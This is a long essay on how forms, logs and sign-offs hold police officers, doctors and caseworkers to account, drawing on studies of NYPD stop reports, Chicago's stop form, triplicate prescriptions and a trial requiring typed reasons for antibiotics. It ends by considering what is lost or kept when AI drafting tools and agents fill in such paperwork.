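# Paperwork as Oversight and the Automation of Administrative Work

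## How forms, logs and signatures hold officials to account

Administrative paperwork consists of the forms, logs, case notes and signed approvals that officials produce while doing other work, such as stopping a suspect, treating a patient or deciding a benefits claim. The people who fill it in mostly regard it as a burden, and much of it is only that. But some of it also limits what officials can do without having to answer for it. An officer who must write down why she stopped a man on the street needs a reason she is willing to put in writing, and a sergeant or a judge can later hold her to it. Computers have been taking over this work since the 1960s, first by storing records, then by calculating decisions, and now by writing the text as well. How this affects the limits on officials depends on the purpose of each piece of paperwork, which is often less obvious than its title suggests.

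### Accountability and the written record

The Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability, in his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor is usually an official or an agency, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. This definition is stricter than the common use of the word as a compliment for good government.

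For Bovens, accountability requires only the possibility of a sanction, which distinguishes it from providing information as a courtesy. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still counts as a forum because consequences can follow indirectly, as when the ombudsman reports to parliament, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. Openness alone is not accountability, since an agency can publish a file that no particular person has a duty to read.

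The forum almost never saw the conduct it has to judge, so it needs either witnesses or paper to establish the facts. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose description of accountability puts establishing facts first. The most useful paper is an audit trail, a record made as the work goes on that lets an outsider reconstruct who did what, when and on what basis. An account that the official writes after a complaint is much less useful. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, describe accountability as "anchored in the mundane yet important practice of record-keeping". They trace the English word to the Domesday survey of 1085, when William I made the property holders of England render a count of what they owned, whereas today rulers are the ones who must give an account.

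The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) put the file at the centre of the modern office. In the translation reprinted in Hurst's *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (2019), he bases the office's management on written documents that officials preserve "in their original or draft form". The other features of his bureaucracy depend on these documents. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and a citizen can appeal from a lower office to a higher one, but the higher office has never met the citizen and must rely on the file. Weber's account is not evidence that files work. He meant his bureaucracy as an "ideal type", a deliberately one-sided model to compare real offices against, not a description of them or a recommendation (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*).

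### Discretion moves from the street to the system

Much of the state's contact with citizens happens where no superior is watching. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as police officers and caseworkers, who deal directly with the public and use discretion. Rules never cover every case, and these workers have too many cases, so they develop routines for coping. Lipsky argued that the routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature therefore has to find out what happens in these encounters to know what its policy is.

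*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines how computers changed officials' discretion, using Dutch student grants as its main case. Grant officers once knew their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. But they also awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The main restraint was the sign-off, a named person's formal approval of a document, by which that person takes responsibility for it. Line chiefs had to sign the officers' decisions, which gave them some control over those decisions.

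Computers entered the student grants office in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the step before it. A template for the decision letter needed fixed categories, the categories needed fixed criteria, and the criteria determined which facts the office collected. By the early 1980s officers were formally responsible for each application but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and a person assessed a case only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency began turning into a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff maintain the systems and do not handle individual cases. Speeding fines were also automated. Before 1990 a Dutch officer could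 let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards cameras and a central computer issued fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed the reduction.

Much of this was an improvement. A program doesn't look out of the window for a car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. But the discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code and must decide what each vague term means. An administrative court later rejected their translation of the rules on student travel expenses. A designer who misreads a rule harms everyone the system covers, not just one caseworker's clients, and a superior's signature on individual decisions doesn't catch the error. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliaments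 review the code, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let citizens raise circumstances the program has no field for.

In a footnote that remains especially relevant, Bovens and Zouridis cite research on expert systems, which found that most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is usually called automation bias. The finding led them to suspect that having a person approve what a computer proposes might be worse than either the old office or full automation.

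They limited their argument to large agencies that apply if/then rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would follow. A fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit is easy to put into code, but a standard such as "reasonable suspicion" is not, which is why police kept writing narrative reports for so long.

### One form, from the street to the court

In the United States, a police officer may briefly detain someone on reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that would lead an ordinarily cautious officer to believe the person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime. Lawyers call this a Terry stop, after the Supreme Court case *Terry v. Ohio*. The New York City Police Department's patrol guide (NYPD, 2021) sets out the paperwork that follows a stop.

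An officer making a stop switches on her body camera and radios the location and the number of people she is stopping. Before her shift ends, she completes a Stop Report for each person on a phone or tablet. She ticks the factors that led to the stop, names the suspected crime in plain language, and describes "in your own words" the facts she relied on. If she frisked the person, she must also describe the facts that suggested a weapon. The first function of the form is to change the officer's conduct, because knowing she will have to complete it gives her some reason to ask, before the stop, whether she could.

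Requiring a form can make officials' conduct worse. In an instructor's script for training serving officers, the NYPD (2018) complains that cops are "avoiding this form like it is toxic", mentions one who lost two days for not filing it, and warns that failing to document a stop is a greater risk to a career than documenting it. An officer can respond to a form by making better stops, making fewer stops, or making the same stops without recording them.

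The report also *preserves evidence*, because it records the officer's reasons before anyone knows whether a dispute will follow. If the stop turns up a gun and the case goes to trial, the defence can compare the officer's testimony with what she wrote that day, and under the exclusionary rule the court can refuse evidence that police obtained unlawfully. NYPD's *Policing Legally* (2018), a guide for recruits, covers the exclusionary rule, the Stop Report and the supervisor's review in a single chapter. Under the older paper procedure, set out in the NYPD's *P.G. 212-11 Stop And Frisk* (2013), the original went to the Criminal Records Section and copies went to a precinct binder and the detective squad. This made the form harder to lose and also made it a source of intelligence on the people stopped. Officers now write those people's names in their activity logs instead of the report.

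Paperwork can also *force a second look*. A supervisor at least one rank above the officer must discuss the stop with her, read the narrative and judge whether the facts amount to reasonable suspicion. This is a checkpoint, a step at which a case cannot proceed until a person has written, checked or approved something. The supervisor can send back an incomplete report. If the report is complete but the stop was unlawful, the supervisor marks the stop as unlawful in a separate field, chooses a response such as retraining or discipline, and still approves the report, because the approval covers the record and not the stop. In 2013 the desk officer only had to instruct the writer "if necessary" and sign. The later design is clearly better, but the second look still comes after the stop and can protect only people stopped later.

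The stop form does little to *support an appeal*. The officer should explain the stop to the person and, unless it ends in an arrest or summons, offer a business card, but her written reasons go to the sergeant. Once the stop is over, there is also nothing to reverse. Supporting an appeal matters far more with an adverse decision, one that takes something from a person, such as a denied claim or a stopped benefit. The person can then take the letter of reasons to the higher office.

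Finally, the forms supply the material for audits. A desk officer files the printed reports in order, and an integrity control officer inspects them and checks the quality of the sergeant's review. The NYPD Monitor (2025) describes how police auditors also sample stop reports from every command, and the command must respond with corrective action. A federal court oversees the department and appointed the monitor, Mylan Denerstein, after the lawsuit *Floyd v. City of New York*. The court has supervised even the form's layout. *NYPD Stop, Question, and Frisk Worksheet (UF-250)*, a researcher's page on the form's history, lists the March 2016 docket entry in which Judge Analisa Torres approved a recommendation on a new stop report form. In *Twenty-Eighth Report of the Independent Monitor*, Denerstein (2026) summarizes the forms as percentages to show the same judge how the department is doing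 on lawfulness, supervision and underreporting.

The percentages are only as reliable as the audits behind them. The monitor had found 59 percent of stops, frisks and searches by the Community Response Team to be lawful. It later emerged, The Fulcrum reported in 2026, that the department had failed to audit some of the unit's stops. Denerstein told the court that unconstitutional stops "went undetected" and that the true figure was probably below 59 percent.

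Missing forms are a harder problem because auditors who sample filed reports cannot find stops that nobody reported. They need a separate record of the same event, such as a radio call or camera footage. The NYPD Monitor (2026) describes review meetings that pursue such cases. One case concerned a sergeant who had lost a supervisory post partly over undocumented stops, kept working with his old team, and then failed to document a stop of three people. His command responded with a negative entry in a feedback tool, which did not satisfy the Chief of Department. When the patrol borough returned for a third meeting in March 2025, reviewers found only two encounters (1 percent) that lacked a required stop report or consent-to-search form.

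A form takes just as long to fill in when it serves none of these functions. The accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "the audit society" refers to the suspicion that many checks examine only other paperwork. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that excess procedure also reduces an agency's legitimacy, because it delays action and keeps people from getting timely help. Anyone arguing to keep a form therefore has to say what function it serves.

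### What software can take over

Rule-based software applies conditions that people wrote in advance, so the same inputs give the same result. It suits decisions that can be reduced to if/then rules. Raso and Adelmant argue in *Bureaucracy*, an essay for the research institute Data & Society, that such software shifts administrative labour more than it removes it. Norway uses government databases to pay child benefit automatically, with no form or caseworker, which saves everyone work. But when a system generates a debt from mismatched data, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did, the recipient has to prove the debt wrong, often without knowing how it arose.

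An AI drafting tool leaves the decision with the official but produces a first draft from a recording, notes or a file, so the official corrects and signs a text that she used to write. Such tools now draft clinical notes from consultations and police reports from body-camera audio. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, an opinion piece, Karl Hopkins, a British practitioner with a background in policing and safeguarding, worries less about invented facts than about tone. A draft can turn a witness's hesitation into confident administrative prose without containing a false statement. Corrections usually leave no trace, so the agency can't distinguish a reliable tool from one whose errors staff are fixing. Hopkins offers no data, but his remedy would cost little. Like Weber's offices, which kept their drafts, agencies would keep the source, the unedited first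 draft and the edit history.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as databases, forms and email. It could collect a claimant's records, complete the assessment, request a missing document, and send the decision. This makes it harder to maintain separation of duties, the internal-control rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it, because one system can now do both in a second.

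| Function | Rule-based software | AI drafting tool | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the writer's conduct | Can demand an entry, but not a true one | The official no longer has to compose the reasons | No official writes anything |
| Preserving evidence | Logs entries and times | Can store the recording and the first draft | Can log every step, if its designers require it |
| Forcing a second look | Can block a case until someone approves it | Can point out gaps; the official checks the machine's text | Can check other people's work, or approve its own |
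| Supporting an appeal | States the rule it applied, with no room for unlisted facts | Writes fuller letters, perhaps with reasons the official never had | Needs a log from which a person can rebuild the reasons |
| Feeding audits | Counts every case | Makes free text easier to compare | Can read every file where people read a sample |

Machines look strongest on evidence and audits. The top row differs because its effect is on the official. If writing a justification makes an officer think, software that writes it for her cannot do that thinking. She may still behave well, but because a camera is running or a sergeant will ask, rather than because of the paperwork.

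### Where responsibility goes

When an official follows an AI system's output, it can seem that no one is accountable for the decision, because the system is not a person. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call a structure that lets responsibility disappear in this way an "ethics sink". They claim that ethics sinks are created by people's decisions about the technology and the institution that uses it, rather than by AI as such.

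Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials answer for their conduct because they can lose rank, pay or liberty, and mind losing them. An AI system may respond to incentives, but its operator can edit or delete that response, so punishing the system is closer to repairing it. In Bovens's terms, the system can supply information to a forum but cannot be the actor who faces consequences, so responsibility has to rest with people. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can bear this responsibility without understanding how a model works internally. If a system marks the disputed points in two documents, a person can read both and check whether it got them right, much as a manager judges subordinates without seeing inside their brains. They derive three requirements: human lines of accountability must be clear and just, humans must be able to verify the output, and AI must not be used in ways that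 damage either the faithful execution of law or the state's long-term capacity to function.

This argument is theoretical and was not tested in any agency. Its first half seems right. An agency that uses a language model can still store drafts and name an approver, and officers at the Dutch grants office were pressing buttons decades before such models existed. The second half shows that verification is possible, but not that it happens. Checking a summary against an hour of audio takes roughly the hour that the tool was supposed to save. Schmitz and Bryson cite automation bias, and they borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she could not steer. By their own standard, an accountable official needs real discretion as well as exposure to punishment, and an official who signs a text she had no time to read is exposed to punishment without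 having that discretion.

Calling the outcome a design decision can also be misleading, because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. Bovens and Zouridis found that in the Netherlands, ministers and administrators approved each change in the regulations and each investment in computers, but there was never an open debate about whether to replace the caseworkers.

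## How having to fill in a form changes what officials do

An officer who knows she will have to write up a stop may decide not to make it. There is good evidence that forms have this kind of effect in policing and medicine, but much less about why. The reason matters once software can do the writing.

A form can influence a police officer through *effort*, because a stop is less attractive when it comes with twenty minutes of typing. It can also work through *thought*, because she has to put her reasons into words and may notice that she doesn't have any, or through *exposure*, because a sergeant, a judge or a journalist may read what she wrote and hold it against her.

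Researchers can in principle tell the effects of effort, thought and exposure apart. The effort of filling in a form affects officials even if nobody reads it. It burdens justified and unjustified decisions alike, though an official who is short of time will presumably drop her least promising cases first. Thought also works without a reader, but the official has to compose the reasons herself, which tick boxes barely require. Exposure requires hardly any writing, but it needs a reader, or at least an official who believes there is one. Most real forms combine all three, so a study can show convincingly that a form changed what officials did without showing which channel was responsible.

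### New York's order to hand in the reasons

On 5 March 2013 James Hall, then the New York Police Department's chief of patrol, sent a memo to the commanders of all patrol units. Officers already had to tick boxes on the stop form and record the details of each stop in their activity logs, the notebooks they carry. The memo told officers to photocopy the log entry and give it to a supervisor after each shift. One day earlier, the plaintiffs in *Floyd*, the lawsuit over the department's street stops, had asked the court to require a written narrative on the stop form. They had wanted this for ten years and did not expect to get it. Hall testified that the timing was a coincidence, while the plaintiffs' lead lawyer called it gamesmanship. Either way, officers had no time to adjust in advance, which makes the order unusually useful for research.

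Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, used the department's records of nearly 3.2 million stops from 2008 to 2015. He concentrated on the roughly 830,000 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon, because these offer a simple test of the officer's suspicion: she either found a weapon or she didn't. The share of such stops that produced a weapon, known as the hit rate, had stayed at around 3.5 percent for years. His method, an interrupted time series, measures whether the hit rate jumped on the day of the order by more than the trend on either side would predict:

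$$\text{weapon}_i = \alpha + \tau\,\text{memo}_i + s(d_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\text{weapon}_i$ is 1 if stop $i$ produced a weapon, $\text{memo}_i$ is 1 from the day of the order onwards, and $s(d_i)$ is a curve in the number of days before or after the order, fitted separately on each side. Mummolo estimated the jump, $\tau$, at 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how flexible he made the curve. Even the lowest estimate means the hit rate rose by more than a quarter overnight.

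The improvement came from officers making fewer stops. The number of weapons found did not change on the day, while weapon stops fell by as many as 120 a day in one of the simpler models. The most flexible models put the fall at 30 to 50 a day, but with only 200 days of data, their estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

Mummolo also interviewed six officers by phone in early 2015. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Another said supervisors used to read the notebook entries only after an allegation or before a court date, but now looked at them without any allegation. The sample was small, and the officers did not all agree.

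This comes close to isolating the effect of exposure, because officers already had a duty to write the narrative and the order's main novelty was that a supervisor would receive it. But the plaintiffs argued that audits had shown officers often skipping the notebook entry, so for some of them the order also meant more writing and perhaps more thinking. Photocopying takes time too. A rise in the hit rate could come from either exposure or this extra effort, since officers who merely wanted to save time would also drop their weakest stops. The number of weapon stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors relaxed their demands for stops, but the hit rate barely moved until officers had to show a supervisor their reasons. This is some evidence against the effort explanation, or at least against the idea that any fall in stops improves the ones that remain.

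All of this evidence comes from forms that officers filled in about their own stops. They could have relabelled failed weapon stops as stops for some other suspected crime, but stops for other crimes fell too, and their hit rate did not change. Officers could also have left unsuccessful stops unreported. Mummolo checked this by looking separately at officers in uniform, whom a citizen can identify in a complaint, and found nearly the same jump in the hit rate for weapon stops. He also argues that hiding a stop is riskier for an officer than reporting an unsuccessful one. That argument looks weaker now than in 2018, because the department's own reviewers have since been trying to track down undocumented stops.

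Only the jump in the hit rate on the day of the order is strong evidence of the order's effect. The hit rate kept rising until the end of 2015, but by then the city had lost the lawsuit and had a new mayor and police commissioner. The number of weapons found also fell over those years, and Mummolo can't rule out that the order contributed. He found no evidence that it closed the racial gap in hit rates, and some signs that it helped white neighbourhoods more.

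### Chicago's longer report and the dispute over homicides

Chicago made a similar change on 1 January 2016. After an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois, and under a new state law, the police replaced a short contact card with a longer Investigatory Stop Report, which required officers to state the facts behind each stop. Recorded stops fell by about 80 percent. Homicides rose from 480 in 2015 to 754 in 2016.

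In *What Caused the 2016 Chicago Homicide Spike?* (2018), Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, and the economist Richard Fowles argued that these two facts are connected. Using regressions, they attribute more than 200 of the additional homicides, and more than 1,000 additional shootings, to the fall in stops. If they are right, the form led to far more deaths than it could plausibly have prevented, and anyone who recommends paperwork to restrain the police has to take that seriously.

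The main difficulty is that other events happened at about the same time. In late November 2015 the city released video of a police officer shooting Laquan McDonald, a Black 17-year-old. The mayor dismissed the police superintendent a week later, and the US Justice Department opened an investigation soon after. Any of these could have made officers pull back or residents stop cooperating, and with only one city and one sudden change to study, a regression can do little to separate the possible causes. Cassell and Fowles considered the video and still thought the fall in stops was the better explanation.

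New York's stops fell much further than Chicago's from their 2011 peak, yet its annual homicides stayed near their lowest level in decades. Mummolo also found no jump in weekly homicides around the 2013 order. He cites work by MacDonald, Fagan and Geller, who found that saturating high-crime blocks with police reduced crime but that most investigative stops there contributed little. This evidence makes it hard to defend a general rule that fewer stops mean more murders. Fewer stops could still have raised homicides in Chicago, because it had far more gun violence per resident and a sudden drop in stops may have different effects from a decline over several years.

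The Chicago episode doesn't show which feature of the new form changed officers' behavior, because the form was longer, required officers to give reasons, and was going to be read by outsiders, all from the same morning and in the middle of a scandal. It does show that officials can respond to a burdensome form by switching to something that doesn't require it. Traffic stops, which did not ordinarily require the new report, more than doubled in Chicago in 2016. A fall in the number of stops is therefore a poor measure of success. New York's result is persuasive because the weapons found on the day held steady while the stops fell.

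### Reports for pointing a gun

Almost all American police departments require a report when an officer fires a gun, but as of 2013 only about 46 percent required one when an officer drew a gun without firing. *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (Jennings and Rubado 2017) compared more than 1,100 city and county departments, using 5,141 fatal shootings between 2000 and 2015. Requiring a report when an officer draws a gun was the only policy it examined that was associated with a significantly lower rate of gun deaths. Jennings and Rubado told Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about their research, that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest death rates had had the rule. They found no relationship between the rule and the number of officers killed.

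Jennings and Rubado say this association may not be causal. Their interviews suggested that the departments most committed to good practice are the ones that choose the rule, and such departments may shoot fewer people anyway. The policy data also come from a 2013 survey, while the data on deaths go back to 2000. A department like the one in Norwich, Connecticut, which added the requirement around 2009, would therefore be counted as having the rule in years when it didn't.

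Studying one department over time avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of department. Dallas introduced a point-and-report rule on 1 January 2013. Shjarback, White and Bishopp (2021), in *Can police shootings be reduced by requiring officers to document*, compared shootings in the ten years before the rule with the six years after. According to their own account of the results, which the blog Grits for Breakfast (2021) reprinted, shootings fell from an average of 15.3 a year to 13.0. The share of cases in which the officer had mistaken something like a phone for a gun fell from 18 percent to 4 percent, and officer injuries declined slightly.

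These numbers are encouraging but small. Six years at 13 shootings a year makes 78, so the 4 percent is about three cases at most, and one or two more would have changed the result noticeably. The statistical decline also began only in late 2015, nearly three years after the rule took effect. If dread of the paperwork explained the decline, officers should have responded from the first day, as they apparently did in New York. A slow decline could mean that supervisors gradually began to use the reports, or that something else changed in Dallas. Shjarback and colleagues say they can only speculate about the mechanism.

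Later research groups the rule with other reforms. *Action or Distraction?* (Chovatia, 2025), an honours thesis at Duke University, reports that Kelsay, Silver and Butler (2023) studied 66 police departments from 2013 to 2019 and found fewer officer-involved deaths under comprehensive force-reporting rules. The thesis's own analysis covers 94 large cities and the reforms that followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Reporting rules were associated with fewer police shootings when cities combined them with chokehold bans and de-escalation policies, but the results for killings were more mixed. Chovatia didn't have each policy's adoption date in each city and treated 2020 as the start for all of them, which makes any effect harder to measure. Because the result combines several policies, it is weak evidence about the effect of reporting alone.

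Jennings and Rubado suggest two explanations. Officers may hesitate when they know paperwork will follow, which could be because of the effort or because a report exposes them to scrutiny. Or they may take the rule as a sign that their department wants them to use force less, which managers could tell them without requiring reports.

### A prescription in three copies

The largest effect attributed to a form comes from medicine. Several American states required doctors to prescribe Schedule II drugs, the most tightly controlled drugs that can be prescribed, on a special state-issued form in triplicate. The doctor kept one copy for several years, and the pharmacy kept another and sent the third to a state agency, which entered it in a database that it used to look for suspicious prescribing. California's programme began in 1939. California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas still had such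 programmes when Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, its slow-release version of the opioid oxycodone, in January 1996.

Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, compared these states with the rest to estimate the effects of OxyContin. In the years after the launch, OxyContin distribution per person was about 50 percent lower in the triplicate states. Hydrocodone, another commonly abused opioid, was in Schedule III and needed no triplicate form, and its distribution was nearly identical in the two groups of states for twenty years. This makes it hard to argue that the triplicate states were just more cautious about painkillers in general.

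Before 1996, the triplicate states had more overdose deaths per person than the other states, and the rates in the two groups moved roughly in parallel. After that, deaths grew faster in the other states. Compared with pre-1996 levels, their overdose death rate had risen by 2.25 more per 100,000 people than the triplicate states' rate by 2002, and by 11.41 more by 2017. Penn LDI (2019), a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports the main estimate from the version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. With the triplicate states' exposure to OxyContin, the other states would have had an average of 45 percent fewer opioid overdose deaths and 34 percent fewer overdose deaths of all kinds each year from 1996 to 2017.

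This probably reflects Purdue's marketing, not just the form's effect on doctors. Purdue ran focus groups before the launch and learned that doctors in triplicate states would hardly ever use OxyContin. The researchers it hired recommended selling only to doctors elsewhere. Alpert and colleagues have no data on Purdue's early marketing in each state, but there is good indirect evidence that it mattered. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their triplicate forms in 1994, so their doctors had recent experience of the rule, but Purdue no longer had a reason to avoid them. NBER's *Tighter Prescription Regulations Limited the Rise of Opioid Use* reports that OxyContin use and opioid deaths were substantially higher on average in those two states than in the five that still had the form. They were also higher in five states where doctors had prescribed very little oxycodone before the launch. From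 2013 to 2016, years after the last triplicate programme ended, payments to doctors linked to OxyContin promotion were still 42 to 72 percent higher per person outside the five triplicate states.

The form reduced deaths partly by discouraging a drug company from marketing in states that required it. This was a real benefit, but nobody planned it, and it depended on one company's decisions about one drug. The evidence comes from only five triplicate states, four of them among the largest in the country, but Alpert and colleagues found that neither population size nor urbanisation explained the result. When they assigned triplicate status at random to other sets of states, they rarely found a gap as large.

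The more direct evidence about doctors is older. When Texas adopted its form in 1982, outpatient prescriptions for Schedule II drugs at one teaching hospital fell by 60.4 percent, and prescriptions for drugs outside Schedule II rose. That rise looks much like Chicago's turn to traffic stops. New York extended its form to benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, in 1989. Prescribing fell by 30 to 60 percent, depending on the patient's insurance, but stayed stable in comparison states.

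Doctors gave Purdue's focus groups two reasons for avoiding the form. Writing triplicates "was more trouble than others", and they did not want to give the government "an excuse to monitor their activities". The study design can't separate the effect of the extra effort from that of the wish to avoid monitoring. Having to think through the decision probably played little part, since the form recorded a prescription and did not ask the doctor to justify it.

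### What the Kentucky mandate says about effort

States later replaced triplicate forms with electronic databases of controlled prescriptions, and some then required doctors to check the database before prescribing. Starting in July 2012, Kentucky required physicians and pharmacists to register with its database and query it before prescribing controlled substances, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The law was meant to work by giving doctors information, such as whether a patient already had opioids from three other clinics, but looking up a patient also takes time.

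*Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2024) separated the effect of hassle from the effect of information by looking at patients who had never taken opioids. The database contains nothing alarming about these patients, so if doctors prescribe less to them as well, the reason is unlikely to be what they read there. Prescribing fell for patients in general, including those new to opioids. An earlier version, *How Do Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce Opioid Prescribing?* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2020), concluded that information clearly mattered but that hassle explained most of the decline.

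This is the best evidence that effort can change behavior by itself. Doctors did not have to justify anything, and the information was harmless in the cases that matter for the comparison. Exposure could still have contributed, because a doctor who has just logged in to a state database may well remember that the state is watching. The effect also did not appear with every database. Ukert and Polsky (2023) studied patients leaving emergency departments in several states between 2010 and 2014 and found that only the broadest mandates reduced opioid prescribing.

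The 2020 version also found that hassle did not deter Kentucky's doctors from prescribing to the patients who would benefit most, which supports the guess that busy officials drop their weakest cases first. Relying on this elsewhere would be risky. A caseworker who finds an exemption form tedious may not drop the least deserving claimants first, since the tedious cases are often the complicated ones.

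### A typed reason for an antibiotic

The best experiment on written reasons concerns antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, against which they are mostly useless. Doctors generally know this, and the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, suggests that more education would therefore achieve little. The researchers tested three other approaches in a 2 × 2 × 2 design, randomly assigning each practice to receive none, some or all of them.

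Meeker and colleagues (2016) reported the results in the medical journal *JAMA*. The trial ran for 18 months in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians. In the "accountable justification" arm, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these diagnoses had to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If she typed nothing, a note that she had given no justification appeared instead. A second approach used a pop-up that suggested other treatments but did not require a reason. The third sent clinicians regular emails saying whether they were among the top performers in avoiding unnecessary antibiotics.

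| Approach | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Change beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Typed justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points lower |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points lower, not significant |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points lower |

The typed justification has the strongest evidence of any form in this literature because it was tested in a randomised trial. But the control group's prescribing rate also almost halved, perhaps because those clinicians knew they were in a study about antibiotics. Most of the drop from 23 to 5 percent among clinicians who had to type a justification would therefore have happened anyway. Because the prompt depended on the diagnosis entered, a doctor determined to prescribe could avoid it by choosing a diagnosis for which antibiotics are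 acceptable.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of thought, although it is the study most often cited for the idea that giving reasons makes people reconsider. Typing one sentence took little effort, but it also exposed clinicians, because colleagues could read the reason in the record, and the researchers chose the word "accountable" deliberately. The other two arms help a little in separating thought from exposure. The pop-up interrupted clinicians without requiring a reason, and its effect was smaller and statistically uncertain. The emails, which compared clinicians with their peers, required no writing but reduced prescribing by about as much as the typed reasons did, within the margin of error. Exposure may therefore explain most of the typed reasons' effect. Testing thought alone would require an arm in which clinicians typed a reason that nobody would ever see, which this trial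 lacked.

The follow-up results also count against the idea that the prompts worked by making clinicians think, at least in the more hopeful version, where writing a justification changes their minds. Linder and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2017 that twelve months after the prompts were switched off, inappropriate prescribing in the justification group had gone back up from about 6 percent to about 10 percent, while it continued to fall in the control group. If clinicians had been persuaded by their own arguments, the improvement should have lasted without the prompts.

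*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), a broader review of trials in children, points the same way. It found that approaches using accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication-based or stand-alone digital ones. Because the review groups together quite different interventions, it offers general support for the effect of exposure but little evidence about written reasons.

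### If AI fills in the form

A person did the writing in all of these studies, so applying their findings to an AI that fills in the form is inference, and some of it could be wrong.

Effort is the simplest case, because the tool is meant to remove it. If an AI agent can query Kentucky's database, read the result and file the record while the doctor talks to the patient, the doctor gets the information without the hassle. The Kentucky evidence suggests that more than half of the fall in prescribing would then disappear. Whether that is a loss depends on which prescriptions the effort was deterring. They were for patients who had never taken opioids, some of whom were presumably in real pain. A legislature that wants fewer opioid prescriptions can limit them openly, but then has to defend the limit, whereas a tedious form reduces prescribing without anyone having to defend it. Reports that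 take less effort may also be more complete. If officers avoid the stop form partly because it is a chore, a tool that drafts it could lead them to record some stops that they now leave out. Officers would also have less reason to switch from street stops to traffic stops if one report were no longer much harder than the other.

The danger is that automating a form will remove its restraint on officials without anyone deciding to remove it, because few forms are officially meant to be burdensome. An agency that buys software to save time will probably count the hours saved and never check whether stops or prescriptions increased.

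When software helps fill in a form, the official still has to think only if she supplies the reasons herself, so the order of the steps matters a great deal. Suppose a tool asks a police officer why she stopped a man and then turns her answer into clean prose. She still needs an answer, and she knows before the stop that she will. If the tool instead drafts plausible reasons from the camera footage, she only has to agree. Reading a good argument for what she has already done is unlikely to show her that she had no reason for doing it, and she may even come to believe the draft. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote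 and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, unlike a police officer defending her own conduct, but the result is still a reason to require the official's own words first.

Little might be lost if filling in forms no longer made officials think. Of the ways a form can change what officials do, this one has the weakest evidence, because no study here isolates it. The antibiotic trial also suggests that people stop reconsidering when the prompt stops, and stock phrases in stop reports show that officers can write a narrative without thinking about it.

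The evidence is strongest for exposure, which can survive automation if an agency keeps the record and somebody reads it. The 2013 New York order worked mostly by changing who saw the officers' notes, and the emails to clinicians worked without any form. A department could let software draft every report and still keep most of what the order achieved, as long as sergeants questioned officers about the reports. Exposure might even increase if software read every report, since sergeants read only some.

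Automated record-keeping could restrain officials less if they don't notice it. Researchers who studied the triplicate prescription programmes believed that paper forms deterred doctors more than electronic monitoring did, because doctors handled a physical reminder of the state's scrutiny every time, while the electronic system stayed largely out of sight. The state received the information in both cases. An official whose records pass quietly between systems may be watched more closely than ever but feel it less, and the restraint depends on what she feels when she decides. So agencies would have to tell officials regularly, with examples, that people look at these records and act on them.

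The other problem is that the officer may not have written the account herself. The New York officers were frightened partly because a supervisor could read their own account of a stop and find it inadequate. If software writes the account, a bad stop can come with a good narrative, and an officer can blame the software when a lawyer finds a detail wrong. Holding her accountable then requires other evidence of what she did, such as the footage, or a record of what she told the tool before it began to write.

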